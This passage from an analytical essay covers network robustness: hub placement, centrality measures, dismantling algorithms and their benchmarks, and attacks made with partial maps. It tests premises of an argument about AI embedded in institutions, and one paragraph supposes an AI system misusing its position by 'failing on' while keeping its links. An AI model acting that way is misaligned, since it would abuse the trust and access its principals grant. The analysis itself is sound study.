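*Fractal and Transfractal Scale-Free Networks* (Rozenfeld, Gallos and colleagues, 2008) gives a cleaner comparison. Its model grows a network by adding new nodes around both ends of every link. One version keeps the original links, so hubs remain directly connected. The other deletes each original link and joins some of the new nodes instead, which keeps the hubs apart. The two networks had the same exponent and the same numbers of nodes, links and loops, but the one with connected hubs broke after an attack removed about 2% of its nodes, and the one with separated hubs after about 9%.

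Separating the hubs therefore made the network more than four times as hard to break, but it didn't make the network robust, since 9% is still tiny compared with the share of nodes that such a network can lose at random. The effect of placement ranges from a moderate gain in this model to near immunity from the loss of hubs in HOTnet.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also examined a map of the internet's routers and found that well-connected routers link to each other more often than expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with Doyle and colleagues, who put such routers at the edge. One possible reason is that a single physical connection can carry many virtual ones, so a map can show more links than the hardware has. Doyle and colleagues warn of this problem and think that it and poor statistics may account for much of the evidence for power laws among routers. Abilene's specifications directly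 support their account, but settling the matter would require a complete map of the commercial internet.

### Domains and routers

Doyle and colleagues conclude that the internet has no hubs whose loss would fragment it, while Albert and colleagues found that their 2000 map of the internet fell apart after an attack removed 3% of its nodes. The two results are compatible because the studies examined different kinds of nodes. Albert and colleagues mapped links between domains (whole networks, which other studies call autonomous systems), while Doyle and colleagues studied the individual routers inside and between those networks.

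A domain can connect to thousands of others because it may have hundreds of routers in many places, so the engineering limits on a single router do not apply to it. The evidence for hubs among domains is fairly good. Broido and Clauset put about half of one large series of domain maps in the Strong grade, and Wang's fit to one such map gives an exponent of about 2.1. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a domain map resembled evenly drawn networks more than grown ones, so its hubs may be less tightly bound together than preferential attachment would suggest.

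Losing the same number of routers would also be a far smaller event, because the domains whose removal broke up the 2000 map were entire networks with many machines each. The domain and router levels are easy to confuse, and Li and colleagues quote a later account in which the attack leaves behind "hopelessly isolated routers".

Doyle and colleagues add that the higher layers of the internet have fewer physical constraints. Cables and routers cost money and have limited capacity, but a web page can link to any other page almost for free. Central hubs are therefore more plausible on the web than among routers. The survey by Serafino and colleagues is consistent with this, since infrastructure networks with costly connections did worst in it.

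### Failing off and failing on

Every simulation described so far removes nodes. Doyle and colleagues call this "failing off", meaning that a component stops working and disappears from the network. The internet copes well with such failures, whether accidental or deliberate, because its protocols, the rules by which its machines exchange data, allow for any component to be absent. The remaining routers detect the loss and send traffic another way. Spare links help, but Doyle and colleagues attribute most of this resilience to the protocols and their built-in feedback.

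A component that is "failing on" stays connected but misbehaves. It still follows enough of the rules for other machines to accept what it sends, and it can do harm through the same mechanisms that make the network robust. Doyle and colleagues give worms, viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks as examples, and consider such failures the internet's real fragility. A worm spreads well because the network delivers its traffic as reliably as everyone else's.

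The distinction also limits what breakdown thresholds can contribute to the argument about embedded AI. An AI system that misuses its position fails on, meaning that its node keeps its links and other parts of the institution keep acting on its messages. One such node might do more damage than the loss of many nodes, or very little if its neighbours check what they receive. A breakdown threshold is the fraction of nodes that must be lost to fragment the network, so it doesn't estimate this damage.

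## What centrality measures count

A breakdown threshold describes a whole network, while claims about the holder of one node usually rely on a centrality score. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 400 such scores and reports that researchers introduce over forty new ones a year. The definition of centrality does not require a score to predict what a node's holder can do. Four measures are in frequent use, and each counts something different.

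### Four formulas

The psychologist Alex Bavelas introduced the idea of centrality in 1948, hypothesizing that a person's influence in a small group depends on their place in its communication network. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, reviewed three decades of measures and noticed that nearly all of them ranked the centre of a star network as the most central position possible. The centre has the most links, lies on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes, and is closest to all the others. Freeman built one measure on each of these properties.

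Freeman treats degree, one of the three measures, as an index of communication activity. Dividing a node's degree by N − 1, the largest possible degree in a network of N nodes, makes it comparable across networks of different sizes.

Closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance from the others:

C(v) = (N − 1) / Σ d(v, w),

where d(v, w) is the number of links on the shortest path from v to w, and the sum runs over all other nodes w. A node with high closeness needs few intermediaries, so Freeman links the measure to independence and efficiency. The formula works only if every node can reach every other, since the distance to an unreachable node is infinite.

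Betweenness, which Freeman had defined in 1977, is

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t),

where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that run through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other nodes. If two shortest paths join a pair and v lies on one of them, the pair adds a half. The highest possible value is (N − 1)(N − 2)/2, and only the centre of a star reaches it. Freeman interprets betweenness as potential for control, because someone who stands between two others can withhold or distort what passes between them.

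Eigenvector centrality, which Bonacich introduced, also takes account of how important a node's neighbours are. The scores satisfy

λ x(v) = Σ x(w),

where the sum runs over the neighbours of v, and λ is the one constant for which every score in a connected network comes out positive. One way to find the scores in most networks is to give every node a 1, replace each node's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, rescale, and repeat until the proportions settle.

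### Two groups and a go-between

Take two groups of five nodes, and link every node to the other four in its group. Then add a node x and link it to one member of each group. These two members are the contact nodes. The network has 11 nodes and 22 links.

Node x has two links, fewer than any other node. But each of the 25 pairs with one member in each group can connect only through x, so its betweenness is 25, the highest in the network. Each contact node lies on every shortest path between the other four members of its group and the six nodes outside it, so its betweenness is 24. The other eight nodes lie on no shortest path between other nodes, so their betweenness is 0.

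| Measure | Node x | Each contact node | Each other node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Closeness | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Betweenness | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| Eigenvector (contact node set to 1) | 0.49 | 1 | 0.90 |

x comes first on two measures and last on the other two. Its eigenvector score is low because it has only two neighbours, even though they have the two highest scores.

The measures often agree more closely than this. *In Social Network Analysis, Which Centrality Index Should I Use?* (Iacobucci, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compares the same four and finds them frequently highly correlated, even in stylised networks where one measure seemed more relevant than the others. *Centrality and Universality in Scale-Free Networks* (Adami, Emdadi-Mahdimahalleh and colleagues, 2024) analyses 47 networks with power-law degrees and fits betweenness as a power of degree. If the exponent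 is 2, as it is for preferential attachment, a node with ten times the links has about a hundred times the betweenness.

Adami and colleagues also write that a high degree does not necessarily imply a high betweenness. The two statements are compatible if the power describes the average and individual nodes scatter around it. Most of their networks were also close to trees. A tree has no loops, so there is only one route between any two nodes, and a node with more links tends to lie on the routes between more pairs. A strong correlation across thousands of nodes can still have a few exceptions like x, which an attacker who looked only at degree would miss.

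### What each measure assumes about movement

Each formula makes sense only for some kinds of traffic, though none specifies what travels along the links. *Centrality and network flow* (Borgatti, 2005) classifies traffic by the route it takes and by how it spreads. Traffic may follow shortest paths, longer paths that never repeat a node, trails that may revisit nodes but not links, or walks that may repeat both. It may move in one piece, as a parcel does, or leave a copy behind, as a rumour does. Copies may go to one neighbour at a time or to all at once.

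Betweenness suits a parcel service because it assumes that items move in one piece along shortest paths, with random choices between equally short ones, and travel in equal numbers between every pair of nodes. Under those assumptions, if each pair sends one item, a node's betweenness is the expected number of items that pass through it on the way between other nodes. Closeness suits traffic that takes shortest paths or is copied to all neighbours at once, since one of the copies will then take the shortest path. Degree counts only a node's immediate contacts. Eigenvector centrality suits influence that spreads to all neighbours at once and can return to where it started, because repeatedly adding up neighbours' scores counts walks of every length.

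Borgatti and Everett (2006), in *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, describe the two basic questions in this approach as how often traffic passes through a node and how long it takes to arrive. In the example, node x handles 25 items for other nodes and is an average of 1.8 steps from them.

Both answers depend on the kind of traffic. Suppose a banknote circulates in the example network, passing at each step from its holder to a randomly chosen neighbour. In the long run it visits each node in proportion to its degree. Node x, which handles the most parcels, has 2 of the 44 link ends, so it holds the banknote about 4.5% of the time, the smallest share of any node. A contact node holds it 11.4% of the time.

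Borgatti's simulations showed that the standard formulas give wrong answers for traffic they were not designed for, and that the most commonly used measures do not suit most of the traffic that interests researchers. Newman (2005), in *A measure of betweenness centrality*, points out that information in most networks does not travel only along shortest paths, and proposes a version of betweenness based on random walks.

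The assumption that all pairs exchange equal traffic is just as strong. If the members of each group exchanged traffic only within their group, x would still have a betweenness of 25 but would carry none of that traffic.

### Nodes that others cannot go around

The assumption about routes matters much less for a cut node, whose removal disconnects some of the other nodes from each other. Node x is a cut node, so anything moving between the groups must pass through it, whatever route it takes. Newman's version of betweenness counts net movement, so it gives x the same 25 pairs. The two contact nodes are also cut nodes, because each is the only way out for the other four members of its group.

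A node can have high betweenness without being a cut node. Suppose the example had a second, longer connection, with another member of each group linked through a chain of two new nodes. Most shortest paths between the groups would still run through x, whose betweenness of 21 would tie with that of the two contact nodes for the highest. Without x, every remaining node could still reach every other, but the average distance between members of different groups would rise from about 3.6 steps to 4.6. Whoever controls x could therefore slow traffic between the groups but not stop it.

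A cut node can also have very low betweenness. In a densely linked network of a thousand nodes, one node might be the only link to an outlying member. Removing the node isolates that member, but the node's betweenness may be only 0.2% of the maximum. Cut nodes show where a block is possible, and the sizes of the parts they separate show how much of the network it would affect.

These distinctions matter for the claim that losing a few hubs breaks a network. The example network splits in half when it loses the node with the fewest links. If a network has no cut nodes, removing any single node leaves the rest connected, whatever its nodes' centrality scores.

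### Choosing a set of nodes

A centrality score ranks nodes individually, but someone who can hold or remove several nodes needs the best combination. The highest-ranked nodes may not be that combination, because their effects often overlap.

Removing x from the example leaves two separate groups of five. The contact nodes, next in the ranking with 24, now have a betweenness of 0, since everyone left in their groups has a direct link to everyone else there. Removing one of them as well only makes its group smaller. A simple measure of the damage is the share of remaining pairs that can no longer reach each other:

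| Nodes removed | What is left | Pairs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| x | groups of 5 and 5 | 56% |
| x and one contact node | groups of 5 and 4 | 56% |
| both contact nodes | groups of 4 and 4, and x alone | 67% |

By this measure, removing the second-ranked node along with the top-ranked node, x, does no more damage than removing x alone. The most damaging pair to remove is the two contact nodes, neither of which is x. Recalculating the scores after each removal wouldn't find this pair, because the first step would still remove x.

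The two contact nodes have the highest degree here only because the groups are the same size. If one group had seven members instead of five, each would have more links than the contact node in the smaller group. An attacker who removed the two best-connected nodes would then take both from the larger group, although removing the two contact nodes would still do more damage.

Borgatti formulated the general task in 2006 as the key-player problem, which has two versions. The first is to find the set of nodes whose removal would most disrupt the network. The second is to find the set of nodes from which something can best reach all the others, such as the people to tell first to spread news. Borgatti found that the standard centrality measures were not optimal for either version.

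In the example, x is the best single node to remove for disruption, but a contact node is best for reaching others in one step, since it reaches five and x reaches only two. Within two steps, x reaches all ten others and a contact node reaches six. Removing the two contact nodes does more damage than removing any other pair, and they are also one of nine pairs that can reach every other node in one step. A count of critical nodes therefore needs a stated purpose. One can check every set by hand in a small example, but large networks have too many, so researchers who work on network dismantling look for good sets without trying them all.

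### When a score predicts leverage

Freeman called betweenness a potential for control. Whether the holder of a node can use that potential to get better terms depends on factors the formula leaves out. In the example, sixteen pairs consist of one ordinary member from each group, and their only route runs through both contact nodes and x. Each of the three can block that route, and each gets full credit for all sixteen pairs. If the three charged for passage, they would have to divide whatever the pairs were willing to pay, and betweenness does not determine how.

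Competition can widen the gap between a node's betweenness and its leverage. If a rival node y links to the same two contact nodes as x, the shortest paths between the groups divide equally between x and y, so the betweenness of x falls by half, to 12.5. Its leverage could fall to almost nothing, because the contact nodes can use whichever of the two charges less.

A centrality measure predicts leverage only if it ranks nodes in roughly the order of the losses their holders actually impose or the terms they actually obtain. Testing this requires one set of data to calculate the scores and a separate set to record outcomes, such as prices, shares of a bargain, or losses to others after a node stopped working. Simulated removals can't serve as the outcomes if the simulation uses the same network map as the scores. If nodes with high betweenness cause the largest simulated splits, two calculations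 on one network agree, but this doesn't show whether anyone in the real network lost money or made concessions.

Early research on centrality did compare network position with outcomes, though not with leverage itself. The first experiments, at MIT in the late 1940s, found that central positions were related to whom group members saw as the leader, but a 1968 review of the many later experiments judged their results inconsistent. Freeman also describes a 1974 study of the steel industry, in which firms that were more central in an informal communication network tended to adopt a new casting process earlier, but the result was not statistically significant. Cook and colleagues compared position with bargaining power and found that centrality did not predict it in their networks.

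A centrality score also has to improve on simpler measures such as size. A large bank is likely to have many links and to cause large losses if it fails, so its centrality may rank it correctly only by tracking size. A useful score should still distinguish between banks of similar size, or firms with similar sales.

Shvydun notes that researchers have systematically validated only a limited number of measures, and often compare new ones with just a few classical ones. With so many available, some will match any given set of outcomes by chance. If 400 measures were independent of one another and had no connection with leverage, about 20 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. Many are closely related, so the number could be quite different. Either way, researchers need to choose the measure before they see the outcomes, or check it on a second network whose outcomes they didn't use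 to choose it.

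## Finding the smallest set of nodes that breaks a network

To test the argument's second premise, that losing a few hubs breaks the network, we need to know how many nodes an attacker must remove. The breakdown thresholds in earlier sections give that number for one order of removal, usually from the highest degree down. An attacker who can choose any set of nodes might need to remove fewer.

### The dismantling problem

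Take a network of N nodes and a target θ, such as 0.10. Network dismantling is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes S such that

(size of the largest component after removing S) / N ≤ θ.

Checking one candidate set is quick, but there are far too many to check them all. A network of 10,000 nodes has about 8 × 10^17 different sets of five nodes, and the number of sets of 1,000 nodes has about 1,410 digits.

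Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016), in *Network dismantling*, proved that finding the smallest set S whose removal leaves no cluster above a target size is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The reason is easiest to see for the strictest target, under which no two surviving nodes may be linked. S must then include at least one end of every link, and finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. For larger targets, Braunstein and colleagues start from a vertex cover problem and attach enough extra nodes to each node that any surviving link between two original nodes joins clusters whose combined size exceeds the target.

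Ren and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Ensemble approach for generalized network dismantling*, note that the dismantling problem has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning a method that gets as close to the optimum as the user asks, in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size and the precision demanded. Researchers therefore use heuristics, which usually find a good set of nodes but can't guarantee the best one. The number of nodes in a heuristic's set is an upper limit on the minimum, since a smaller set may exist.

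### Ranking the nodes

A network of 16 nodes and 18 links shows how the main heuristics differ. Node A links to node B and to five dead ends, which are nodes with a single link. Four separate routes run from B to node C, each through two intermediate nodes. A has six links, B has five and C has four. Suppose the goal is to leave no component larger than six nodes. Removing B and C is enough, because the remaining components are four pairs and a group of six made up of A and its dead ends. Removing any single node is not enough.

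The simplest heuristic ranks the nodes once and removes them in that order. Ranking by degree removes A first, although this cuts off only the five dead ends. Removing B next still leaves a component of nine nodes, which breaks up only when C is removed, so the method takes three removals instead of two.

A fixed ranking also becomes outdated as the network shrinks. In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (2002), Holme, Kim and colleagues ranked nodes by degree or by betweenness, either once at the start or again after every removal. They tested these four rules on a coauthorship network of scientists, a map of internet domains and four kinds of model network. Recalculating the scores usually did more damage.

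In the example, B starts with a betweenness of 66, A with 60 and C with 12, so a fixed ranking removes B and then A. But removing B leaves A at the centre of a small separate piece, and A's betweenness falls to 10 while C's rises to 24. A recalculated ranking therefore removes C next and meets the target in two steps.

Recalculating degree or betweenness after each removal doesn't always help. In the example, removing nodes by degree starts wastefully with A either way, because A has the most links at the outset. Holme and colleagues also tested a small-world model, in which nearly all nodes have similar degrees and a few links act as shortcuts. Once about a quarter of its nodes had been removed, recalculated degree did the least damage of the four rules. Recalculated betweenness is also slow, because each round takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of links.

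A node's surroundings can reveal more than its degree at a lower cost than betweenness. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, introduced a score called Collective Influence:

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) × Σ (k_j − 1),

where k_i is the degree of node i, and the sum runs over all nodes j exactly ℓ steps away from it. Subtracting 1 leaves out the link by which a path arrives, so the score is high for a node with many onward links that is surrounded by others with many onward links. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates the degrees of its neighbours, and repeats until no large component remains.

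With ℓ = 1, the score of A in the example is 5 × 4 = 20, because its five dead ends contribute nothing and B contributes 4. B scores 4 × (5 + 4) = 36 and C scores 3 × 4 = 12. Removing B drops A's score to zero, so the algorithm removes C next and meets the target in two steps.

Under the Collective Influence score, a node with few links can outrank a hub if hubs surround it. Morone and Makse call such nodes "weak nodes" and consider them among the most influential. On a network of Twitter users, rankings by degree and similar measures needed about 50% more nodes than Collective Influence to break up the network, partly because many of the hubs were clustered together.

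Braunstein and colleagues disagree about the weak nodes. Their algorithm found sets of nodes whose removal breaks up a random network of 78,125 nodes with an average degree of 6. A typical set included about 460 nodes with four links or fewer. When they barred the algorithm from removing such nodes, the set grew by only about 50 nodes, or 0.2%. Weak nodes can therefore be useful, but an attacker can nearly always replace them with better-connected ones.

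### Breaking the loops first

Trees, which have no loops, are easy to break, because removing at most one node in 1,001 is enough to leave no piece larger than 1,000 nodes. Dismantling a network therefore mostly means removing its loops. In large random networks whose degrees do not vary too widely, removing every loop takes almost the same number of nodes as dismantling the network.

The method of Braunstein and colleagues has three stages. The first, called Min-Sum, looks for a small set of nodes whose removal destroys every loop. It does this by passing estimates along the links of how keeping or removing each node would affect the total number of removals, until the estimates settle. The second stage cuts up the remaining trees. The third puts back removed nodes whose return would not make any component too large. The third stage matters in real networks because they contain many short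 loops inside tight clusters, and breaking these loops does little to separate one part of the network from another. On a network of 1.13 million YouTube users, the third stage reduced the share of nodes removed from 5.7% to 4.0%.

On the Twitter network of 532,000 users, the three stages together found a set of about 18,000 nodes (3.4%), compared with 5.6% for Collective Influence. After the set was removed, the largest component had fewer than 1,000 nodes. On a random network with an average degree of 3.5, the set contained 17.8% of the nodes, close to the optimum of 17.5% estimated with methods from statistical physics.

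A network can have many good sets. Braunstein and colleagues ran the first stage 1,000 times on one random network, breaking ties differently each time, and got 1,000 different sets. The sets differed in size by at most 40 nodes, but two sets shared 82% of their nodes on average. When they removed the nodes that appeared most often across all the sets, they had to remove 20.1% of the network instead of 17.8%. As in the example of two groups and a go-between, the individually strongest nodes did not make the best set.

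CoreHD, a simpler algorithm from Zdeborová, Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks*, does nearly as well. It uses the 2-core, which is what remains of a network after repeatedly stripping away nodes with fewer than two links. Stripping is only a way to find the loops, and the stripped nodes stay in the real network. On the 16-node example, the algorithm works as follows:

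1. Strip the dead ends. The five dead ends around A go first, and then A, which now has only its link to B. The 2-core consists of B, C and the eight intermediate nodes.
2. Count links within the 2-core. B and C have four each, and the intermediate nodes have two each. A no longer counts.
3. Remove the node with the most links in the 2-core. B and C tie, so the algorithm picks one at random, say B.
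4. Strip again. The four routes from C now lead nowhere, so the whole 2-core disappears. No loops are left.
5. Break the trees. The largest is C with its four arms, nine nodes in all. Removing C leaves only pairs, and the largest component is now A with its five dead ends.
6. Try to put nodes back. Returning either B or C would create a component of at least nine nodes, so both stay out.

The algorithm removes only B and C, the smallest possible set. It does not remove A, the node with the most links, because A is not part of any loop.

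On a random network of 50,000 nodes with an average degree of 3.5, CoreHD had to remove 18.5% of the nodes to shrink the largest component below 1% of the network. Recalculated degree had to remove 22.3%, and belief propagation-guided decimation (BPD), a slower method that also passes estimates along links, had to remove 17.8%. In a separate test on a random network of 200 million nodes, CoreHD took 64 minutes on an old desktop computer, while BPD took 23.5 hours. An attacker with a complete map of a network would therefore need little computing power to choose which nodes to remove.

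Results vary far more on real networks than on random ones. With the same 1% target, CoreHD removed 0.4% of the nodes in an email network and 39% in a citation network. It removed only 1.5% of the nodes in a road network with 1.4 million nodes, although road networks lack large hubs. Road networks probably break easily because a line drawn across a road map crosses relatively few roads.

Hubs make it possible for a small set of nodes to break a network. In *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026) prove that a set whose removal destroys every loop must contain more than (L − N)/(K − 1) nodes, where L is the number of links, N is the number of nodes and K is the largest degree. In a network of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, the set must contain more than 1,111 nodes if no node has over 10 links, but the bound falls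 to 50 if the largest hub has 200. The actual number may be much higher than this minimum.

### How many nodes the best methods need

Studies have used different networks and targets, which makes their results hard to compare. *NETBREAKER* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods on the same 185 social, biological, transport, communication and other networks, which ranged from 14 to 1.69 million nodes. Each method had to remove nodes until the largest component contained at most 10% of the original nodes. The table gives the median share of nodes each method had to remove and the equivalent number in a network of 10,000 nodes.

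| Method | Median share removed | Nodes out of 10,000 | Networks on which it finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.773 | 7,730 | 100% |
| Degree, fixed ranking | 0.200 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Degree, recalculated | 0.161 | 1,610 | 100% |
| Collective Influence | 0.137 | 1,370 | 95% |
| Min-Sum | 0.109 | 1,090 | 97% |
| CoreHD | 0.107 | 1,070 | 100% |
| BPD | 0.107 | 1,070 | 98% |
| Betweenness, recalculated | 0.103 | 1,030 | 67% |

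Recalculated betweenness has the lowest median in the table, but each median covers only the networks on which that method finished. Recalculated betweenness finished on none with more than 100,000 nodes, so its median comes from a different and smaller group of networks. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on every network and placed failures last, BPD came first, followed by CoreHD and Min-Sum.

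Twelve of the methods use machine learning, and they did not consistently beat the older ones. Only one of the twelve, FINDER, finished on all 185 networks, and its median was 0.153. The best median among the twelve was 0.114, from a method that finished on 91% of the networks.

Studies that introduce a new method tend to report better results for it than other studies do. *Learning Network Dismantling without Handcrafted Inputs* (Tian, Ferraro and colleagues, 2025) found that its learning-based method, MIND, outperformed the best earlier methods. The paper judged methods by how small they kept the largest component over the whole sequence of removals. By a similar measure that stops at the 10% target, MIND came fourth in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, and its median share of nodes removed was 0.147. Explosive Immunization, an older method that Tian and colleagues had ranked below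 MIND, came first.

In a network of 10,000 nodes, the best methods typically remove more than a thousand, over 200 times a handful of five. Better algorithms seem unlikely to close that gap, because on random networks the best ones are already close to the estimated optimum, and Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay observe that rival methods usually differ by only a percentage point or two. This is less certain for real networks with many short loops, as the improvement from 5.6% to 3.4% on the Twitter network showed, but an improvement of that size would still leave hundreds of nodes to remove.

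A small fraction of a network is only a few nodes if the network is small. A tenth of a 50-node network is five nodes. Tian and colleagues broke a social network of 610 people down to the 10% target by removing 7% of them, or about 43. The premise that a few nodes are enough is therefore more plausible for a small group of large institutions than for the thousands of machines or staff inside them.

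The benchmark covers only networks in which every link runs both ways, but many real links, such as payments or citations, have a direction. The connectedness of a directed network is usually measured by the largest set of nodes that can all reach one another by following the direction of the links. *Optimal dismantling of directed networks* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists one citation network in which this set holds only 17% of the nodes before any attack. The paper's method finds links that run against the network's overall hierarchy, from higher levels to lower ones, and removes the nodes with the most important such links. It outperformed CoreHD and Min-Sum on all 15 real directed networks tested, so the count for an undirected version of such a network may overstate how many nodes an attacker must remove.

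### When hubs cost more to remove

These counts treat every removal as equally difficult, but a large, well-protected hub may be harder for an attacker to take over than a minor node. In *Generalized Network Dismantling*, Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018) gave each node a removal cost and looked for the set with the lowest total cost instead of the fewest nodes. In their main tests, a node's cost is proportional to the number of links it has when removed, so the total cost is the share of the network's links that disappear.

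One method divides the network in two along a boundary that is easy to cut, treating a link as harder to cut if the nodes at its ends have many links. It then finds a set of nodes that is easy to remove and includes at least one end of every link across the boundary. It removes those nodes and repeats the process on each part until the pieces are small enough.

In one online social network, Min-Sum reduced the largest component to 80% of its original size by removing 5% of the nodes. These included all the large hubs, so removing them also removed 40% of the links. Removing nodes at random until the same number of links was gone reduced the largest component further, to about 75%. The method of Ren and colleagues avoided the hubs and reduced it to 62% with the same number of links removed. It reached 80% after removing half as many links as Min-Sum.

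The team also tested a cost that did not depend on links. In the world airport network, they made the cost of closing an airport proportional to its passenger traffic. To reduce the largest component to 80%, Min-Sum closed airports that handled 25% of all passenger traffic, and the team's method closed airports that handled 6%.

These results weaken the case for attacking hubs. If the effort of removing a node rises in proportion to its degree, removing a hub no longer cuts more links for the same effort, and nodes with fewer links that lie between dense regions can be better targets. By this measure, some networks are hard to break with any method. Halving the largest component of an online social network with 1.63 million users required removing 69% of its links with the new method and 91% with Min-Sum. Magnien and colleagues had already found that networks with and without hubs looked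 much more alike when they counted lost links instead of lost nodes.

The assumption about cost is less well supported than the calculations based on it. Ren and colleagues use a node's degree as a stand-in for its cost when no better information is available, and they did not measure what it takes to disable or take over real nodes. Some hubs are well protected, but a shared password could give access to a hub as easily as to any other node. If all nodes cost the same to remove, the problem reduces to its original version and hubs become valuable targets again.

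### Collapse near the end

The best sets also do most of their damage near the end of the removal process. Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, studied the removal of links instead of nodes. At each step they removed the link that contributed most to the network's loops, and then recalculated. The largest component stayed almost whole until the last loops disappeared, then collapsed abruptly.

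Removing a link on a loop doesn't split a network, because that link is never the only connection between two parts. A random network with an average degree of 4 collapsed only after about 51% of its links had been removed. The researchers found the same abrupt collapse in random and power-law networks, and their simulations suggested that it also happens in real networks.

Removing nodes with CoreHD can also break a network abruptly. In the 50,000-node random network of Zdeborová and colleagues, the largest component shrank suddenly after 18.3% of the nodes had been removed, when the last loop broke. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the largest loss from a single removal had a median of 18% of all nodes with CoreHD, compared with 5% with recalculated degree.

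Explosive Immunization starts from an empty network, adds nodes in an order that delays the growth of a large component, and then reverses that order to get a sequence of removals. It needed to remove a median of 11.9% of the nodes, compared with 10.7% for CoreHD, but it kept the largest component smaller along the way. This helps an attacker who can remove only a few nodes, since removing ten well-chosen nodes from a minimal set of a thousand might disconnect almost nothing.

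## Attacking a network whose structure is only partly known

The methods in the last section choose nodes from a complete and correct map, which few attackers have. The argument's fourth premise is that an attacker can identify the important nodes from outside, or with partial knowledge of the network. Simulations support this for networks with large hubs, where very little information is enough to find most of the hubs. The premise is weaker when degrees are more even, when the map is missing whole nodes, or when someone hides nodes.

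### A bias towards hubs

One way to model partial knowledge is as a bias. Gallos, Cohen and colleagues (2005), in *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, removed nodes one at a time, with the chance of choosing node i given by

W(i) = k_i^α / Σ k_j^α,

where k_i is the node's degree and the sum runs over all nodes. If α is 0, every node is equally likely to go, which is random failure. If α is positive, well-connected nodes are more likely to go, and a very large α amounts to removing nodes in strict order of degree. If α is negative, hubs are safer than other nodes, as when a university maintains its main routers better than its desktop computers.

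The table shows how the breakdown threshold falls as α rises, for a scale-free network with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1. The thresholds for α = 0.25 and α = 0.5 are solutions of equations derived by Gallos and colleagues, who state the other thresholds directly.

| α | Chance that the first node removed is among the best-connected 1% | Breakdown threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | close to 100% |
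| 0.25 | 2% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 48% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| all hubs known | 100% | 7% |

A small bias toward hubs has a large effect because it applies at every step of the attack. With α = 0.25, a hub with 10,000 links is only ten times as likely to be chosen at each step as a node with one link. But by the time the network breaks, about a third of the single-link nodes remain, while the hub has about a one in 50,000 chance of having survived.

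Gallos and colleagues also treat α as the sum of two parts, the attacker's knowledge and the hubs' inherent vulnerability. If the attacker's knowledge contributes 1 and strong protection of the hubs contributes −1, α is 0 and the attack does no better than random failure. Even without such protection, an attacker facing a threshold of 25% must remove 250,000 nodes from a network of a million.

### Seeing a few nodes at a time

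Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, modeled an attacker who sees the exact degrees of n randomly chosen nodes at each step, removes the best connected of them, and then sees a new sample. This is random failure when n = 1 and a targeted attack when n covers the whole network. In random networks with an average degree of 4, samples of about ten nodes worked almost as well as complete information.

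Scale-free networks need larger samples, and the required sample size n grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes N. A large hub has more links than nearly every other node, so the attacker removes it as soon as it appears in a sample. The chance that a given hub has never appeared by the time a fraction p of the network remains is p^n. After the attacker has removed half the nodes, this chance is one half if n = 1, about one in a thousand if n = 10, and about one in a million if n = 20. The network has fewer than N hubs, so probably none are left once p^n is below 1/N, which happens when n exceeds log N / log(1/p).

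Liu and colleagues derived the result more exactly. For exponents between 2 and 3, the fraction of nodes still present when the network breaks is proportional to

N^(−δ/n), where δ = (3 − γ)/2.

If n is fixed, this fraction shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so the attacker has to remove nearly everything. If n grows in proportion to log N, the fraction stays the same at any size.

However, samples of this size are not equivalent to complete information. Solving the equations of Liu and colleagues for a million nodes, an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1 gives a breakdown threshold of 99% for n = 1, 90% for n = 2 and 29% for n = 14, which is about the natural logarithm of a million. The threshold falls to 7%, close to the full-information value, only when n is about 100. With n = 14, the attacker removes 290,000 nodes and looks up a degree about four million times, so the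 model describes someone who knows little at any one moment but can keep sampling.

### False and missing links

*The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack* (Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues, 2014) simulated attacks guided by maps with both missing and false links. The true networks had 2,500 nodes and an average degree of 4. Some were random and others were scale-free with an exponent of about 2.06. The researchers made a map of each network by deleting some of its links at random and adding false links between random pairs of nodes. At each step they removed the node that ranked highest on the map, recalculated the ranking, and measured the largest component of the true network. They averaged the results over 50 networks.

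In the random networks, attacks worked noticeably less well when the map lacked a quarter of the true links and had an equal number of false ones. Missing links weakened the attacks more than the same number of false links did, probably because missing links distort the top of the ranking most. When a quarter of all links are missing, a node with eight links loses two on average, but some such nodes lose none and others lose four. The same number of false links gives every node about one extra link, whatever its degree.

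Errors of this size made so little difference in the scale-free networks that Melchionna and colleagues tried much larger ones. They deleted 75% of the true links from the attacker's map and added as many false links as there had originally been true ones. The attacks still needed only slightly more removals than with a perfect map to halve the largest component. The errors slowed the attacks only beyond that point.

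Hubs still rank highest on such a map because they have so many more links than other nodes. With these errors, a hub with 400 links keeps about 100 of them and gains about four false ones, while a node with two links appears to have four or five. Random errors would have to be extremely uneven to reverse that order.

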